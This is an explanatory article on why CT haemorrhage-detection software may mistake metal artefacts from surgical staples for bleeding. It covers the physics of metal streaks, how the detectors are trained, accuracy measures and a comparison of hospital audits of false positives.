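# Shortcut features in medical AI: surgical staples mistaken for haemorrhage

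## The reported error, and how metal streaks come to resemble blood

In machine learning, a shortcut feature is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label stands for, so the correlation can fail on other data. In medical imaging, the label is usually a disease, and the shortcut can be almost anything that often appears in the same images, such as a chest tube or signs of an earlier operation. A model that relies on the tube may do well on the scans its developers collected but wrongly detect the disease in a patient who has the tube without it.

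One possible case involves surgical staples. Deena Mousa, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, mentioned it in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a Works in Progress article of 25 September 2025 that is partly about why image-reading software does worse in hospitals than on benchmarks. Mousa wrote that human readers benefit from context, and cited a radiologist's account of a model that "labels surgical staples as hemorrhages". The stated reason was that staples leave bright streaks in the picture.

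That sentence is the only evidence. Mousa doesn't identify the radiologist, product, hospital or type of scan, or say how many cases there were. The newsletter Understanding AI republished the article with the sentence unchanged. The radiologist noticed wrong results on scans with staples, presumably more than once, but the explanation about bright streaks could be the radiologist's or Mousa's own. That explanation is physically plausible, but nobody has published a test of it.

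The word "labels" is also ambiguous. Some programs outline the suspected blood, while others only mark the whole scan as suspicious. The radiologist could have seen an outline sitting on a staple or a streak, but without outlines could only have noticed that scans with staples kept coming up positive.

The remark most likely refers to computed tomography (CT) of the head, and to software that looks for intracranial haemorrhage, meaning bleeding inside the skull, in or around the brain ("a bleed" for short). Surgeons use staples to close skin, including the scalp, and also to join bowel and lung, according to *Assessment of MRI issues at 3-Tesla for metallic surgical implants*. *Absorbable intradermal closure of elective craniotomy wounds* (Paolini, Morace and colleagues, 2008) describes sutures or metal staples as the traditional way to close the scalp after a craniotomy, an operation in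 which the surgeon opens the skull. Hospitals routinely perform head CT after such operations, partly to look for bleeding, as *Routine Post-op CT in cranial surgery* (Qoqandi et al., 2020) notes. A patient can therefore have new staples in the scalp during a scan meant partly to find a haemorrhage.

### From X-rays to shades of grey

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the head from many directions and measures how much of the beam emerges along each straight line, or ray. For a beam of a single energy passing through a uniform material, the loss follows Beer's law, which *A Micro-Computed Tomography Technique to Study the Quality of Fibre Optics* gives as I/I₀ = e^(−μs). Here I₀ is the intensity that enters, I is the intensity that leaves, s is the length of the path, and μ is the attenuation coefficient, which measures how strongly the material weakens the beam per centimetre. The negative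 logarithm of I/I₀ is therefore μs. For a ray that crosses scalp, bone and brain, it is the sum of the μs values for the three materials.

A single ray gives only the total attenuation along its line, not where on the line it occurred. But the rays cross at many angles, so a computer can work out what slice of tissue would produce all the totals. The full set of readings for one slice is called its sinogram. Filtered back-projection, the classic method of turning a sinogram into an image, sharpens the readings with a mathematical filter and then spreads each one evenly along the line it came from. A dense object appears as a bright spot because the contributions from the many lines through it add up there.

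The computer then converts each attenuation coefficient to Hounsfield units (HU), which StatPearls, an online medical reference, describes as a relative measure of radiodensity. The formula is HU = 1000 × (μ − μ_water)/μ_water, which puts water at 0 and air at about −1000. Reference works give slightly different values for tissues. *CT Terminology*, a teaching page, puts brain at 20 to 40 HU and fresh blood at 55 to 75. Neurosurgical Atlas' *Neuroradiology* lists white matter at 20 to 35, grey matter at 30 to 40, clotted blood at 75 to 80 and skull bone at 600. Medical Algorithms' *computed tomography ct density in hounsfield units* gives values up to 85 for blood and 100 to 1000 for calcium. Lemmens, Montandon and colleagues (2008), in *Impact of metal artefacts due to EEG electrodes in brain PET/CT imaging*, explain that the ordinary scale on clinical scanners stops at 3071 HU and that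 every metal object receives that value.

Fresh blood thus differs from brain by about 40 HU, or one per cent of a scale of some 4000 HU. According to Neurosurgical Atlas, even this difference can be absent in a patient with severe anaemia, whose blood contains so few red cells that a fresh bleed can have the same density as the brain around it.

A screen that spread all 4000 units over its greys would make a bleed almost invisible. Radiologists therefore use a display window, which spreads a narrow range of HU over the whole grey scale and turns everything above that range white and everything below it black. A window is defined by its centre (the level) and its width. *Development and Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Detection of Critical Findings* (Chilamkurthy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes haemorrhage-detecting software built at the Indian company Qure.ai. Its network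 received a brain window with level 40 and width 80, which runs from 0 to 80 HU, and a bone window with level 500 and width 3000. The table shows where each material falls in the two windows, as a percentage of the way from black to white.

| Material | HU | Brain window (0 to 80) | Bone window (−1000 to 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0 | black | 33% |
| Brain | 20 to 40 | 25 to 50% | 34 to 35% |
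| Fresh blood | 55 to 85 | 69% to white | 35 to 36% |
| Calcium | 100 to 1000 | white | 37 to 67% |
| Skull | about 600 | white | 53% |
| Metal | 3071 (the cap) | white | white |

In the brain window, the densest blood, a fleck of calcium, the skull and a steel staple all appear equally white. The bone window separates the staple from blood but shows blood and brain as nearly the same grey. Software that receives both windows, as Qure.ai's network does, has the information it needs to tell metal from blood. The staple itself should therefore be easy to rule out, but the streaks are harder.

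### How metal produces streaks

A streak artefact is a bright or dark line in a CT image that corresponds to no tissue. Zopfs, Lennartz and colleagues (2020), in *Virtual monoenergetic images and post-processing algorithms effectively reduce CT artifacts*, attribute the streaks around metal in the head to a combination of beam hardening, photon starvation and scatter. All three distort the measurements along rays that pass through metal, and reconstruction spreads the errors into tissue without metal.

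Beam hardening occurs because an X-ray tube emits photons of many energies. Matter stops low-energy photons more readily than high-energy ones, so the share of high-energy photons rises as the beam travels through it. Each millimetre of metal therefore removes a smaller fraction of the beam than the one before, and the simple form of Beer's law, which holds for only one energy, does not apply.

A toy calculation shows the size of the effect. It is purely illustrative, with numbers that make for easy arithmetic. Let a beam contain equal numbers of photons at two energies, and let metal attenuate the lower energy at 8 per cm and the higher at 3 per cm. A ray crosses one staple 0.1 cm thick. The scanner, which counts all the photons together, records

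−ln(0.5e^(−0.8) + 0.5e^(−0.3)) = 0.52.

Now let a ray cross two such staples in a row. If the attenuation simply added up, the reading would be 1.04. In fact it is

−ln(0.5e^(−1.6) + 0.5e^(−0.6)) = 0.98.

After the first staple, 38 per cent of the surviving photons have the lower energy, down from half, so the second staple adds 0.46 rather than 0.52. The shortfall grows quickly with the amount of metal. A ray passing lengthwise through half a centimetre of staple wire gives 2.11, whereas five times the single-staple reading would be 2.60.

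The shortfall of 0.06 from two small staples in line is more than three times the extra attenuation from a bleed two centimetres across. If water attenuates the beam at 0.2 per cm, a round figure for CT, blood that is 40 HU denser than brain attenuates it by an extra 0.008 per cm. Over two centimetres, that adds 0.016.

A bleed adds its 0.016 to the rays that cross it at every angle, so their readings all fit extra density in one place, and the reconstruction puts a bright patch there. The staple error, by contrast, occurs only on the few rays that pass through both staples. From every other direction, each staple measures 0.52. No slice of tissue fits both sets of readings, so the computer spreads the missing attenuation along the line that joins the staples, producing a dark band. Radiopaedia's *Beam hardening* describes this pattern of dark bands between two dense objects.

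The bright lines come from the filter. Filtered back-projection sharpens the picture by subtracting from each ray's neighbours a fraction of what it adds along the ray, about 40 per cent on either side in the simplest textbook version. When the ray's reading is too low, the filter subtracts too little, and the lines next to the dark band end up too bright. In the toy example, an error of −0.06 in one ray leaves about +0.02 on each of its neighbours. A real scanner has hundreds of views and smoother filters, so these figures can't be converted to HU, but the sign of the effect is right. Wherever metal makes a dark streak, brighter ones tend to run beside it.

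Photon starvation is the extreme case. *In situ phase contrast X-ray brain CT* explains that when a ray passes through so much metal that hardly any photons arrive, noise dominates the signal at that part of the detector. The logarithm amplifies this noise when counts are low. If a detector should count four photons and by chance counts two, the reading is too high by 0.69, whereas a chance loss of a hundred photons out of ten thousand shifts it by only 0.01. These errors go in both directions, and a reading that is too high directly produces a bright streak. A thin staple probably doesn't cause photon starvation by itself, since it lets through 60 per cent of the photons in the toy example, but a dense aneurysm clip or several staples lengthwise in one line might.

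Scatter adds a further error. Some photons bounce off tissue and reach a detector that lies on a different ray. Behind metal, where the direct beam is weak, these stray photons make up a large part of the total, so the measured attenuation is too low. They have little effect where the direct beam is strong. If, again for illustration only, stray photons add 2 per cent of the original beam to every detector, the reading is too low by 0.02 for a ray through air and by 0.15 for a ray through the half-centimetre of wire.

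Manufacturers build corrections for some of this into the scanner and sell further software to suppress metal artefacts, with mixed results. The remaining artefacts are more visible on a narrow window. *In situ phase contrast X-ray brain CT* likewise notes that artefacts from bone can go unnoticed on a display that also covers dense structures, but can overwhelm the faint contrasts of the brain.

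### How bright the streaks are, and how far they reach

Zopfs and colleagues measured artefacts from metal inside the skull in 35 patients in whom surgeons had clipped an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) or filled it with a metal coil. They compared 50-square-millimetre areas of the bright and dark artefacts with matching tissue that had no artefact, usually on the opposite side of the brain. The bright artefacts averaged 47 HU above normal tissue and the dark ones 78 HU below, both with a wide spread (standard deviations of 32 and 81).

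Brain tissue measures 20 to 40 HU, so a streak of average brightness, which adds 47 HU, raises it to 67 to 87 HU, the density of fresh blood. No display window can separate two things that have the same HU, so such a streak looks as bright as a bleed in both the brain window and the bone window. If the radiologist's remark is right, this is the physical reason for it. The staple can be identified by its density, but a reader or a program has to recognise the streak by other signs, chiefly its shape and the metal it points back to.

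The figure may not apply directly to staples. The study included only patients whose artefacts were strong enough to hamper diagnosis, so the average leaves out milder cases. Twenty-nine of the 35 had needed treatment because of a bleed, and the scans took place about ten days later on average, so a little of the extra brightness may have been real blood. Clips and coils also lie inside the skull, surrounded by tissue, whereas scalp staples sit outside it.

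Other implants also produce a mixture of light and dark. *Multidomain CT Metal Artifacts Reduction Using Partial Convolution Based Inpainting* (Pimkin, Samoylenko and colleagues, 2019) describes both in scans of patients whose malformed brain vessels doctors had blocked with coils or with a liquid containing metal powder. The proportions vary, though, and dark lines dominated in *Radiolucent Skull Clamps for Intra-Operative Imaging*, a test of head clamps on containers of water. If staples behaved like those clamps, the bright streaks that Mousa mentions would be the smaller part of the artefact.

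Published measurements of whether streaks from scalp staples reach the brain are hard to find, so one has to infer from similar metal objects. In Radiopaedia's *Streak artefact due to leads*, an experiment with an artificial head, a few thin monitoring leads lying next to the head caused obvious streaks, and further leads made them worse. Metal discs that record the brain's electrical activity (EEG) from the scalp so often cause substantial artefact that staff have to remove them before a head scan and put them back afterwards, according to *Utility of CT-compatible EEG electrodes in critically ill children* (2015). *Aluminum Thin Film Nanostructure Traces in Pediatric EEG Net* adds that metal electrodes and leads produce streaks of both low and high attenuation that obscure the anatomy beneath.

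Lemmens and colleagues measured the effect of such discs indirectly. They studied 20 epilepsy patients who wore gold electrodes during a combined CT and PET scan (PET maps the uptake of a radioactive tracer, and the machine uses the CT image to correct the PET image). When the ordinary CT image was used for this correction, the PET values came out 5 to 7 per cent too high in most of the brain. Metal on the scalp can therefore upset measurements deep inside the head. This does not show that the CT image itself was too bright by that much, because the correction also mishandles the metal on every line that passes through an electrode, and that alone would raise the values in the brain without any streak. The two physicians who inspected the PET images saw false hot spots at the electrodes but nothing abnormal in the brain.

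The only direct measurement of streak length comes from breast CT. *Feasibility of In Vivo Metal Artifact Reduction* examined twenty artefacts from small metal markers and surgical clips. The streaks extended a median of 30.5 mm from the metal (range 11 to 51 mm), and the smallest marker caused the shortest. They stayed within the slices that contained the metal. In a simplified head model, Lemmens and colleagues placed a skull 5 mm thick at a depth of 10 mm, which puts the brain about 15 mm below the surface. In such a head, a streak of median length from a scalp staple would extend roughly 15 mm into the skull cavity, and the shortest would end in the bone. This estimate is rough because a breast scanner is a different machine and the breast has no skull to add beam hardening. But it makes it plausible that some staple streaks reach the outer part of the brain, which is also where blood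 collects when it leaks between the brain and the skull.

Artefacts can mislead human readers too. *Understanding and Mitigating Unexpected Artifacts in Head CTs* (2016), a review for specialists in brain imaging, warns that they can mimic or hide disease and so lead to a wrong diagnosis.

### How software learns to flag a bleed

Chilamkurthy and colleagues describe their method in unusual detail, so it serves as an example here, although nothing connects their product with the one in Mousa's article. They started with 313,318 head scans from centres in India, each with a radiologist's report. For the haemorrhage detector they selected 4,304 scans, and people noted which types of bleed were visible in each of the 165,809 slices. About four fifths of the slices showed no bleed, though only 944 of the scans had none.

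The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes the pixels of a slice and produces a score between 0 and 1 for each type of bleed. At first the scores are worthless. A procedure called back-propagation compares them with the human labels, works out how a small change in each adjustable number would reduce the error, and makes those changes. After many rounds, the scores are mostly high for slices with blood and mostly low for the others. A second, simpler program combines the scores from all the slices into one for the whole scan.

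The network learns from pixels and labels, with no definition of blood. It can learn any pattern that reduces its training error, including shortcut features that a radiologist wouldn't accept as signs of bleeding. The staple error isn't necessarily an example of this, since a streak could also cause the error simply because it looks like blood, or because similar images were rare in the training data.

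Two details of the program's design could affect how it handles metal. First, it shrinks each slice to 224 by 224 pixels before the slice enters the network. CT slices are commonly 512 by 512, as those of Zopfs and colleagues were, so each pixel the network receives blends about five of the original ones. A thin staple, or the fine straight edge by which a person would recognise a streak, may become less distinct. Second, the complete system gives nine scores: one for any haemorrhage, five for its types, and one each for skull fracture, for a shift of the brain's midline and for pressure on the brain. None is for metal or "artefact", so the network cannot report a streak as a streak. Any effect the streak has appears in those nine scores. A bright streak that passes for blood may raise the haemorrhage scores, and a dark one that covers a real bleed may lower them.

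The developers choose a threshold score, and the software flags every scan above it. Some programs then reorder the radiologist's worklist so that urgent cases come first, as Works in Progress describes. American regulators treat such triage software as an aid. A licensed physician still has to read the scan and sign for it, so a false positive (a flag on a scan that shows no bleed) doesn't become a diagnosis by itself. But it does move a patient with staples ahead of others in the queue, and the radiologist has to spend time working out why.

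### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of scans with a bleed that the software flags, and specificity is the share of scans without a bleed that it doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold for flagging a scan catches more bleeds but causes more false alarms. Chilamkurthy and colleagues reported results at two thresholds, one with a sensitivity of about 0.9 and the other with a specificity of about 0.9.

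A radiologist looking at a flag wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this scan really shows a bleed. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged scans that do show one. It depends on how common bleeds are among the scans (the prevalence):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

A PPV means little without the prevalence. In the larger of the two test sets that Chilamkurthy and colleagues used, 11.8 per cent of the scans had a bleed. On 10,000 such scans, a hypothetical program with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9 would flag 1,064 of the 1,182 with a bleed and 882 of the 8,818 without, so its PPV would be 55 per cent. Part of the smaller test set was deliberately rich in abnormal scans, and 61 per cent of the scans in that part had a bleed. The same program's PPV there would be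 93 per cent.

Specificity can hide errors on scans that show staples. Suppose that 100 of those 8,818 scans without a bleed show them. If the program treated these scans like any others, it would flag ten. If it flagged all hundred, it would be wrong about every one of these patients, yet specificity would drop only from 90 to 89 per cent, which few people would notice in a table of results. The error becomes visible only when someone counts post-operative scans (those of patients who have had surgery in the region) separately. Chilamkurthy and colleagues removed such scans from both of their test sets before they measured anything, so the way their software handles a stapled scalp could not have affected those accuracy figures. The exclusion rules for the smaller set list burr holes, shunts and clips.

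## Audits of haemorrhage detectors in hospital use

Several hospitals have run haemorrhage-detecting software on months of ordinary head scans, compared its flags with radiologists' verdicts and sorted the false positives by apparent cause. Most of their lists include artefacts and about half include surgery, but none lists staples separately. Most audits also do not count the patients who had had an operation, so it is hard to tell how often the software wrongly flags a post-operative scan.

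### Audits from 2025 and 2026

In the emergency department of Geneva University Hospitals, a resident writes the first report on a head scan and a senior radiologist checks it. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, ran software from the Israeli company Aidoc alongside them for three months. Neither group could see the software's flags, which went to a separate archive. Measured against the senior radiologists' final reports on 2,153 scans, the software had a sensitivity of 84 per cent and a specificity of 94.4 per cent, compared with 96.4 and 99.6 per cent for the residents. On the 1,822 scans without a bleed, the software produced 101 false positives and the residents about eight.

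A radiologist with more than twenty years' experience checked the coloured overlays on the flagged scans. Thickening of the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, accounted for 35 of the 101 false positives. Dense masses and artefacts accounted for 16 each, and calcifications and blood vessels for 10 each. The other 14 were miscellaneous, including dense cortex and surgical material. Some may have been staples, but Pedrini and colleagues don't report how many involved surgery. They describe the artefacts as beam hardening, without distinguishing those caused by metal from those caused by bone. They note that nearly everything on the list is dense on CT.

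False positives were far more common at a Danish hospital. In *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026) tested version 1.0 of iSchemaView's RAPID ICH on emergency scans from 2021. Of the 781 scans without a bleed, the software wrongly flagged 203, a specificity of 74 per cent, and a first-year resident wrongly flagged 72. Two neuroradiologists attributed 71 of the software's 203 errors to thickened dura, 58 to calcium in the choroid plexus, the tissue that produces the brain's fluid, and 14 to streaks or beam hardening. They attributed another 24 to "post-surgical changes or intracranial tumors", without separating the two.

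Those 14 leave out the worst cases, because before the test a resident removed 36 of the 880 scans for being incomplete or badly degraded by motion or metal. The neuroradiologists counted as a bleed any finding above 60 HU inside the skull that had no other explanation. A metal streak of average brightness lifts brain tissue above 60 HU, so a person has to recognise the streak to keep it from counting as blood.

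Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, evaluated qER on 682 scans of patients with head injuries in Poitiers, France. qER is made by Qure.ai, which also made the detector that Chilamkurthy and colleagues described. The software produced 46 false positives on 584 scans without a bleed. On review, 16 of these seemed to be due to calcification, nine to beam hardening, seven to tumours, six to normal structures such as the large veins, and eight to other causes.

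The Poitiers team also says that, in its experience, the tool does worse in neurosurgical patients with shunts or pressure probes, mainly because of metal artefacts, but gives no figures. Of everything in these audits, this comment is closest to the radiologist's remark in Works in Progress.

*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, covering 67 medical organisations in Moscow. It used a random sample of 3,409 scans, each processed by one of three commercial services. The services wrongly flagged 293 of the 2,308 scans without a bleed. Radiologists, who could see the software's results, wrongly flagged four. One service had a specificity of 75 per cent, and the other two had 91 and 92 per cent.

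The Moscow sample included follow-up scans after brain surgery, so staples could have caused some of the 293 false positives, but Khoruzhaya and colleagues did not tally the causes. The percentages they quote in their discussion for post-operative changes and artefacts come from an older Swiss audit, so they don't independently confirm that audit's findings.

The biggest recent audit is a conference abstract that Emily Mungovan and colleagues presented at the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. Aidoc reproduces the text on its website. The audit covers 14,707 emergency head scans from one hospital network in 2024, excluding scans from the night hours, when radiologists had no access to the detection software. The software, a commercial program that the abstract doesn't name, flagged 632 scans, and reviewers judged 243 of the flags false. The abstract lists calcifications,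 post-operative changes, tumours and artefacts such as beam hardening or motion as common causes, but gives no numbers for them.

The abstract gives a PPV of 72.2 per cent, and *Widget helps alleviate false-positive AI results for ICH*, Carey's trade report on the talk, repeats it. That figure does not match the counts. If 243 of 632 flags were false, 389 were correct, and the PPV is about 62 per cent. Dividing 632 by the sum of 632 and 243 gives 72.2 per cent, so somebody probably treated all 632 flags as correct and added the 243 false ones to get the total.

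### Why a rare finding yields many false alarms

The Geneva software had a higher PPV than the network's software in the American abstract (73 against 62 per cent), but it also wrongly flagged more of the scans without a bleed, 5.5 per cent against 1.7 per cent (243 of roughly 14,300). Its PPV was higher because bleeds were more common in Geneva, where 15.4 per cent of scans showed one. In the network, the confirmed flags amount to 2.6 per cent of all scans. The true prevalence there must be somewhat higher, since the reviewers looked only at flagged scans and so could not find bleeds that the software missed.

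*Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled 51 studies and found a sensitivity of 94.5 per cent and a specificity of 95.3 per cent. To isolate the effect, suppose a single program with exactly these values reads 10,000 scans in each place.

| | Bleeds in 15.4% of scans | Bleeds in 2.6% of scans |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 1,540 | 260 |
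| Correct flags (94.5% of these) | 1,455 | 246 |
| Scans without a bleed | 8,460 | 9,740 |
| False flags (4.7% of these) | 398 | 458 |
| PPV | 79% | 35% |

The number of false flags hardly changes, because most scans at both hospitals show no bleed, but the number of correct flags falls to about a sixth. A radiologist at the second hospital would find that two in three flags are wrong, and might well think the software is worse.

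The Poitiers figures show this within one hospital. Among patients with major injuries, 38 per cent had a bleed and the PPV was 82 per cent. Among those with minor injuries, 10 per cent had a bleed and the PPV was 56 per cent, even though the software's specificity was higher in that group than in the major-injury group (93 against 87 per cent).

### Older audits

The products in the earlier studies have since changed, and a new version can produce more or fewer false positives. The maker of RAPID ICH reported to American regulators a specificity of 100 per cent for version 3.0, up from 94.3 per cent for version 1.0. The Danish hospital measured 74 per cent for version 1.0, so such figures may not hold in a given emergency department. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, ran an early and a later version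 of a Siemens prototype on the same 996 scans in Würzburg. The developers had aimed to miss fewer bleeds, and the later version missed 12 instead of 23, but its false positives doubled from 22 to 44. The paper's pictures of typical false positives include beam hardening, again without a count.

Among the older audits, the one from Basel covers surgery in the most detail. In *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images*, Seyam, Weikert and colleagues (2022) followed Aidoc's software through its first year in the emergency department and included every scan, regardless of image quality or previous surgery. Of 157 false positives, they classed 37 (23.6 per cent) as defects left by surgery or stroke, 31 (19.7 per cent) as artefacts and 24 as tumours. The flags in the first group were easy to recognise as surgical sites or stroke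 damage. The software therefore flagged some surgical sites, but the paper's text doesn't give separate counts of surgery and stroke patients among the 37.

*Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* (Kundisch, Hönning and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the same company's program on 4,946 scans from 18 German hospitals. One network in the program marks regions that might be blood, and a second step discards those it classifies as harmless, so a false positive has passed both stages. Of 88 false positives, the reviewers attributed 16 to beam hardening and 24 to a mixed group of unusual calcifications, dense brain tissue and dural patches, which are sheets surgeons use to close gaps in the dura.

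In the German audit, the published examples of beam hardening show flags just under the frontal skull, where thick bone hardens the beam without any metal. The reviewers had metal artefact as a separate category of possible cause, but the results list no false positives under it. One reason may be that the program rejects scans with severe metal artefacts before analysing them. It excluded 46 scans at this step because of poor image quality. One of the published false positives does have a metal artefact, from the valve of a shunt (a tube that drains fluid from the brain). The overlay on that scan covers a dural patch, folds of the dura and some brain tissue. Without the overlay, a radiologist might easily have blamed the streaks from the valve for the false positive.

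According to Health Imaging's *Algorithm's 'unexpected' weakness raises larger concerns about AI's potential in broader populations*, Andrew Voter and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison compared Aidoc's software with a neuroradiologist on 3,605 emergency scans from 2019. The software performed significantly worse in patients with previous neurosurgery, whereas image quality made no difference. A later review, *Deep learning in neurosurgery*, also reports the finding about surgery. The image-quality result does not rule out streaks as the main problem after surgery, because a general quality rating also covers blur and noise. Neither account specifies whether the software produced more false positives or missed more bleeds in these patients.

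In Britain, a company that reads scans remotely for hospitals audited the haemorrhage detector qER. Pettet, West and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, report 69 false positives among 1,315 scans from 44 hospitals. The auditors attributed 21 to motion, 15 to tumours, 14 to calcium and 10 to dense venous sinuses. They had no category for surgery or metal, and left five unexplained. The manufacturer's warnings do list artefacts, post-operative defects and metal implants as known causes of inaccurate results, but they give no error rate and cover missed bleeds as well as false positives.

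Detailed reports of single cases are scarce. *False Positives in Artificial Intelligence Prioritization Software for Intracranial Hemorrhage Identification* (Cardoso, Adly and colleagues, 2023) describes two post-operative patients in Miami whose scans Aidoc's software wrongly flagged for haemorrhage. In the first patient, the software marked packing material that surgeons had left after removing a pituitary tumour through the nose. The second patient had a brainstem tumour and had just received a shunt and a second implanted catheter. The software marked a dense part of the tumour, as a follow-up MRI confirmed. Neither flag involved staples, and the second seems to have been unrelated to the operation, although a tally by type of patient would have counted both as post-operative errors.

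The table sets the audits side by side. "Some of" means that surgery shares a category with other causes.

| Audit | Setting | Software | Scans without a bleed | False positives | Due to artefacts | Due to surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedrini and colleagues | Geneva, emergency | Aidoc | 1,822 | 101 | 16 | some of 14 |
| Antulov and colleagues | Denmark, emergency; worst artefacts removed | RAPID ICH 1.0 | 781 | 203 | 14 | some of 24 |
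| Mabit and colleagues | Poitiers, head injuries | qER | 584 | 46 | 9 | no category |
| Khoruzhaya and colleagues | Moscow, 67 organisations | three services | 2,308 | 293 | not counted | not counted |
| Abstract on Aidoc's website | one network, daytime and evening | not named | about 14,300 | 243 | not counted | not counted |
| Pettet and colleagues | Britain, 44 hospitals | qER | 1,203 | 69 | 21, all motion | no category |
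| Seyam and colleagues | Basel, emergency | Aidoc | about 2,590 | 157 | 31 | some of 37 |
| Kundisch and colleagues | Germany, 18 hospitals | Aidoc | 4,679 | 88 | 16 | some of 24 |

### A share of errors is not a rate

The Basel result doesn't show that the software handles post-operative scans badly, even if surgery caused up to a quarter of the false alarms. That depends on how many of the scans without a bleed came from patients with an old operation or stroke, and the paper doesn't give this number. Overall, the software wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of the scans without a bleed. If 200 of those scans came from patients with an old operation or stroke, 37 false positives would mean an error rate of 18.5 per cent, three times the average. If there were 600 such scans, the rate would be about 6 per cent, and surgery and stroke would make no difference.

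The share of false positives due to artefacts can also mislead when one compares hospitals. Per thousand scans without a bleed, the Danish software raised 18 false alarms that reviewers attributed to streaks or beam hardening, and the German software raised three. But artefacts explain 7 per cent of the false positives in the Danish audit and 18 per cent in the German one, because the Danish software made so many errors of other kinds. The rates in Geneva, Basel and Poitiers were 9, 12 and 15 per thousand. Artefacts of all kinds therefore cause false alarms on very roughly one scan in a hundred without a bleed. Metal accounts for an unknown part of these, and staples for a smaller part still.

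For patients with staples, the relevant figure is how often the software flags scans without a bleed after surgery. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* (2026) reports a similar figure for a different procedure, in which doctors treat a stroke from inside the blood vessels. The software flagged 46 of 298 scans without a bleed (15.4 per cent), about three times the pooled rate in the meta-analysis. Routine radiology reports were wrong on 11 of them. False flags mostly occurred where dark, dead tissue lay next to tissue or vessels of normal or slightly raised density, so metal was probably not the main cause. The procedure also does not require opening the skull. The result still shows that software can have a much higher error rate in a treated group than in emergency patients at large.

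### Evidence that surgery and metal matter little

The best figures for post-operative scans come from Sydney, and they show the software performing well. In *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2023) tested a program called VeriScout. Its developers had removed all post-operative scans and all scans with severe metal or motion artefacts from the training data, so one would expect it to make more errors on such scans. The test set of 527 consecutive scans from one hospital included them, and a neuroradiologist graded the artefacts on each from none to severe.

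Forty-five of the scans showed signs of recent or old brain surgery. VeriScout flagged all 20 that had a bleed and one of the 25 that did not, a specificity of 0.96, the same as for the whole sample. Among 89 scans that had metal artefacts but no bleed, it wrongly flagged two, a specificity of 0.98. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither surgery nor severe artefact reduced its performance.

This is evidence that not every detector will mistake staples for a haemorrhage, and especially that leaving such scans out of training isn't enough to produce the error, but the evidence is limited. With only 25 scans, the 95 per cent confidence interval for specificity runs from 0.80 to 0.99, so the true rate of false alarms after surgery could be anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent. The paper doesn't report how many of the 45 patients still had staples. Surgeons remove staples once the wound has healed,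 so patients with an old operation would have had none. The metal was mostly in dental fillings, earrings and ear implants, which cause streaks across the lower parts of the brain on a scan, whereas staples from a craniotomy often sit higher up.

The paper reports results for all scans with metal artefacts and separately for those with mild or moderate ones, so the results for severe artefacts can be found by subtraction. VeriScout made no false alarms on the 72 bleed-free scans with mild or moderate artefacts, so both errors were among the 17 with severe ones. That is a rate of 12 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for the whole sample. If two errors had fallen at random among the 89 scans, both would have been in the severe group only about one time in thirty. This suggests that the program may cope with ordinary streaks but fail on the worst, although the evidence comes from only two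 scans and a comparison that nobody planned in advance.

The Sydney sample also shows how a department that monitors only PPV could miss a problem with staples. Bleeding is common after brain surgery, and 44 per cent of the post-operative scans had a bleed, against 12 per cent of the others. A program with the pooled sensitivity of 94.5 per cent might wrongly flag one in five post-operative scans without a bleed, more than four times the pooled rate. Among 100 post-operative scans, it would then raise 42 correct flags and 11 false ones. Its PPV would be 79 per cent, as good as that of the imaginary program at Geneva's prevalence.

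Kiefer, Kopp and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model*, also found little sign that artefacts matter. They tested a Siemens program that runs on the scanner. Like VeriScout, it was trained without scans that showed signs of surgery. The program removes the skull from the image before it checks for blood, so a staple in the scalp would presumably disappear, but its streaks across the brain would remain. It produced 39 false positives on 432 scans in Erlangen. Four (10 per cent) had pronounced beam hardening, compared with 8 per cent of the correct flags. Excluding all scans with marked beam hardening or motion raised the PPV only from 56.7 to 58.2 per cent.

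The comparison is weak evidence on whether artefacts cause false alarms. Leaving out those scans removed 12 correct flags and 11 false ones, so the PPV could hardly change. A better test would compare how common artefacts were in the 39 scans that the program wrongly flagged and in the 341 bleed-free scans that it correctly left unflagged, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 341 had artefacts. Even that test would have been weak, with only four cases of beam hardening. The study makes it unlikely that artefacts explain most of this program's errors, but it could have missed a smaller effect.

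### How reviewers assign a cause

The error categories in these audits reflect the people who chose them as well as the software. Reviewers in Poitiers attributed nine of qER's errors to beam hardening and had no category for motion, while British auditors of another version of qER attributed 21 to motion and had no category for beam hardening. Different scanners and patients may explain some of that difference, but so may the reviewers' habits. A scan often contains several possible causes of an error. The German team found nine false positives with more than one equally good explanation, and an elderly patient with scalp staples may well also have calcium in the brain and a thickened dura.

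Some false positives have no visible cause. Seyam and colleagues describe a large flag across the opening at the base of the skull "for no apparent reason", and several of VeriScout's false positives also showed no visible abnormality. The Basel team concluded that one cannot know how features that people notice, such as motion or thick bone, affect the algorithm. Because staples are easy to see, a reviewer who finds them on a wrongly flagged scan can easily blame them for the error, even if the software would have flagged the scan without them.

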